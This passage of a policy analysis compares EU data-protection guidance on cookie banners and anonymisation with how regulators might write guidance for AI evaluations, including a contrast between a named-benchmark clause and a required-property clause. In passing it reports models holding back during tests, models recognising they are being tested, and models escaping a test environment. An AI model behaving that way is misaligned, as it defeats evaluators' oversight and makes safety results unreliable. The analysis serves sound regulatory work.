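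The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice already requires companies that sign it to record how and why they change their safety frameworks, with a version number and a date. The chapter has no review date of its own, though. Its lead drafters warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the latest developments and work out what they meant for the Office.

The support for this recommendation is indirect, because the data protection record contains no such annex. A precedent from scientific publishing is mixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the TOP Guidelines, which a committee proposed in 2015. They had a formal advisory board and a public comment process, but a substantially updated version did not come out until 2025.

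Frequent changes also cost money. Spanish website operators, for example, had to redesign their banners twice within a year. Scheduling a review doesn't ensure that a committee will agree on changes. An annex would be quicker to change only if a small team could revise it without a full vote, and that team would then be making decisions that significantly affect companies, with little accountability.

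### Pair guidance with checks and enforcement

French websites did not visibly change after the CNIL's 2020 recommendation or its deadline, but many added a reject option after the fines on Google and Facebook. In the UK, nearly all the large sites that first failed the ICO's test passed after the regulator contacted them. Letters from the campaign group noyb also prompted changes, without a fine. These cases are good evidence that site owners make changes when someone checks their sites individually, but weaker evidence about the effect of fines, because reject options were spreading across Europe at the same time.

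Checks mainly improve what the checker looks at. Many popular sites added a reject option and then ignored users' choice to reject. An AI regulator that checks only whether a developer ran a test may likewise get many tests that provide little information.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including the weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It is unknown whether the Commission will use these powers often enough to influence developers.

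### Settle differences between authorities

The authorities published conflicting advice on cookie banners, and France and Italy still expect banners to offer different ways to refuse cookies. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) reports similar confusion elsewhere. Companies told the Commission that authorities in three member states disagreed about the legal basis for using personal data in clinical trials, and that some authorities did not follow the EDPB's guidelines. Arnal also notes that the UK quickly decided whether Meta could train AI on its users' public data, while the EU deliberated for months.

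This is the weakest of the six recommendations. Dimova and colleagues call for more uniform guidance, but their study did not test whether disagreement between authorities reduces compliance. Reaching agreement also takes time, which is one reason the anonymisation update was so slow. Authorities can also agree on a position that turns out to be wrong. The EDPB supported the strict view of pseudonymised data before the Court of Justice, and the Court rejected it.

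A better recommendation is for authorities to publish what they agree on and list what they don't, as the cookie taskforce did. EU authorities have less to settle about the most capable AI models, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for those models. Internationally, institutes can agree on only so much. The American institute joined the network's consensus but will "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026).

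### Narrow rules and broad principles

Officials who follow this advice still have to decide how specific to make their guidance. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a book chapter on regulating advanced AI, illustrates the choice with driving, where a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle.

When a reject button is required, companies know exactly what to do, and anyone can see whether the button is there. But a company can meet the requirement with a button that does nothing, and about two-thirds of the sites in one crawl ignored a refusal.

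The duty to obtain freely given consent is a broad standard, like a rule to drive at a reasonable speed. It covers banner designs that nobody has invented yet, and a fake button clearly breaches it. But it was so open that the authorities disagreed about whether it required a reject option. The code of practice has the same weakness, since it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what this means in practice. They report that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

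Guidance can also accidentally turn a principle into a narrow rule. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that strict duties soften once a regulator publishes guidance. Enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed the guidance only has to fix the problem going forward. If so, a test the regulator mentioned as an example may become the only one developers run.

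### One clause written two ways

Suppose a regulator wants developers to find out how well a model writes software, because the same skill could help attackers. Here are two invented clauses:

- **Named benchmark:** "Before release, the developer runs SWE-bench Verified. If the model solves fewer than 90% of the tasks, the developer may skip further tests of software ability."
- **Required property:** "Before release, the developer shows that its test would reveal software ability above the limit it has set. It reports how often its grading rejects correct work, the smallest ability the test can reliably detect, how it kept the tasks out of the training data, and how it checked whether the model holds back in tests."

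The named version is a realistic option. The first two drafts of the EU's code gave benchmarks as an example of best-in-class evaluations, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes. The events of 2026 would have affected the two clauses differently:

| Event | Named benchmark | Required property |
|---|---|---|
| February: OpenAI announces that SWE-bench Verified has lost its value | Developers keep using it until the regulator amends the clause | Developers must repair it or use another test |
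| July: NIST launches tests on unseen data | Results do not count | Results can count as evidence |
| July: reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment | No effect | No effect |
| August: the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on these models | An official checks one score | An official must judge a technical report |
| December: UK AISI reports that a model often suspects it is being tested | No effect | Developers must respond, but have no proven method |

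The February announcement undermines the named benchmark most. If faulty grading rejected correct repairs on 15 of every 100 tasks, a perfect programmer would score 85%, and the developer of an equally good model could skip further tests. The other fault, that models had seen some of the problems in training, is less dangerous under this clause because a score that is too high only leads to more testing.

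Under the property clause, the developer would have to test the grading software on some repairs that experts know to be correct. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the joint document of the AI institutes' network, similarly recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. But the clause does not guarantee a careful check. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI's announcement, and a developer could have submitted a superficial review in 2025.

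Both clauses list properties, so they cover only the ones their drafters thought of. The drafters did not think of containment, which failed in the escape that PYMNTS described.

The December finding concerned tests of behaviour, so it does not show that models hide their ability to write software. The property clause still requires the developer to investigate. Nobody can yet prove that a model is not hiding an ability, so a strict official could reject every answer, while a lenient one could accept a paragraph of reassurance.

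For some risks, a regulator could hardly write the first clause. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared existing benchmarks with the risks in the EU's code and found almost no coverage of loss of human control. It warns that a developer could report extensive testing and still leave whole categories of risk unexamined.

The property clause holds up much better under these events, but it takes more of officials' time and gives developers less certainty. A regulator could reduce both problems by putting the property in its main text and listing acceptable tests in the annex, each with an expiry date. With that arrangement, the team responsible would have had to delete only one line in February 2026.

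### Where the comparison with data protection breaks down

Millions of websites use cookies, but the EU's code was written with at most about 15 developers in mind. The Commission can therefore examine each one individually, which is how the ICO got results from large websites. It may lose this advantage if many more models pass the Act's threshold. A dozen companies are also too few to measure the guidance's effect statistically, as researchers did for cookie banners.

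Anyone can test a cookie banner by loading the website and clicking "reject", but outsiders rarely see an AI developer's tests. Campaigners and academics, whose checks worked for cookies, can therefore check only the models that developers open to them. The Commission's inspection powers are the closest substitute, but the public has to trust the inspectors. The company has some protection, because it gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and its outside experts can normally see the evidence.

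**Awareness of tests.** A table of patient records does not change when someone attacks it, but an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. Some websites also treat crawlers differently from people, but researchers can check for this by comparing a crawler's results with a manual visit. Nobody has an equally simple check for an AI model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that models' awareness of tests has clearly undermined some existing evaluations, but that it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed ones. If testers calculate a detection limit by assuming that the model behaves normally, the limit may therefore be far too optimistic.

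Data protection authorities mostly judge what other organisations have done with data. AI institutes also run evaluations themselves, so they can learn from their own mistakes and correct their guidance sooner. But a government that writes the rules, runs the tests and keeps the details secret has little reason to reveal that its method failed. The two teams were able to attack the search records because the Commission had published its rules, and nobody could do the same with the American framework.

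These differences weaken the recommendation on outside checks the most. Testers should still report detection limits but add that the figures assume normal behaviour.

### How specific the guidance should be now

*From Principles to Rules* makes the clearest case that laws, regulations and standards should avoid detailed requirements for evaluations until the science matures. Its reasons are that there were no established best practices in 2024, that specific rules could soon become obsolete, and that developers know best how to bring out the abilities of their own models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI also avoid detailed requirements. It links this to how quickly evaluation changes, which makes prescriptive rules "both fragile and quickly obsolete".

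The failure of SWE-bench Verified supports the point about obsolescence. The argument from expertise is less convincing, because expertise doesn't help much if a company profits from the wrong answer. Avast was a security company and still told users that their browsing histories were anonymous. *From Principles to Rules* does recommend quite specific rules on what developers disclose, because their interests may differ from the public's.

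Others want scientists or standards bodies to go first. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, should help establish which evaluations are trustworthy and what they cost. It argues that regulators would benefit even from learning that experts do not agree on any biosecurity test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests turning selected guidelines into formal requirements as institutions come to agree on them. EU legislators also gave standards a central role. This approach is slow, however, and even the first harmonised standard under the AI Act took more than three years.

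The case for detailed official guidance now comes mainly from people who run tests. Brännvall and colleagues want data protection authorities to explain how to validate a re-identification test, and the complaint by Charnock and colleagues about "appropriate" access also supports more detailed guidance. NIST already publishes detailed voluntary texts. The latest is the draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, compared with, say, using an internet search. A mistake in a voluntary draft does much less harm than a mistake in a rating that companies rely on to show compliance.

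More detailed guidance could also raise costs without improving safety. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that regulators have no method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate, so they may demand too much or too little. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) goes further, arguing that scores on safety benchmarks do not indicate how a model will behave after release and rejecting the comparison with crash tests for cars. If that is right, a benchmark could not certify a model as safe, however detailed the guidance. Benchmarks could still reveal danger, just as a successful attack on a dataset can disprove a claim that it is anonymous, even though a failed attack cannot prove that claim.

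Most of this disagreement is about how to test rather than what developers should report, although the institutes' network has not agreed on how flexible a report template should be. A regulator could start with facts that developers can supply whatever method they use, such as who ran the test, how many attempts they made and how often the test gave the wrong answer when the right one was known.
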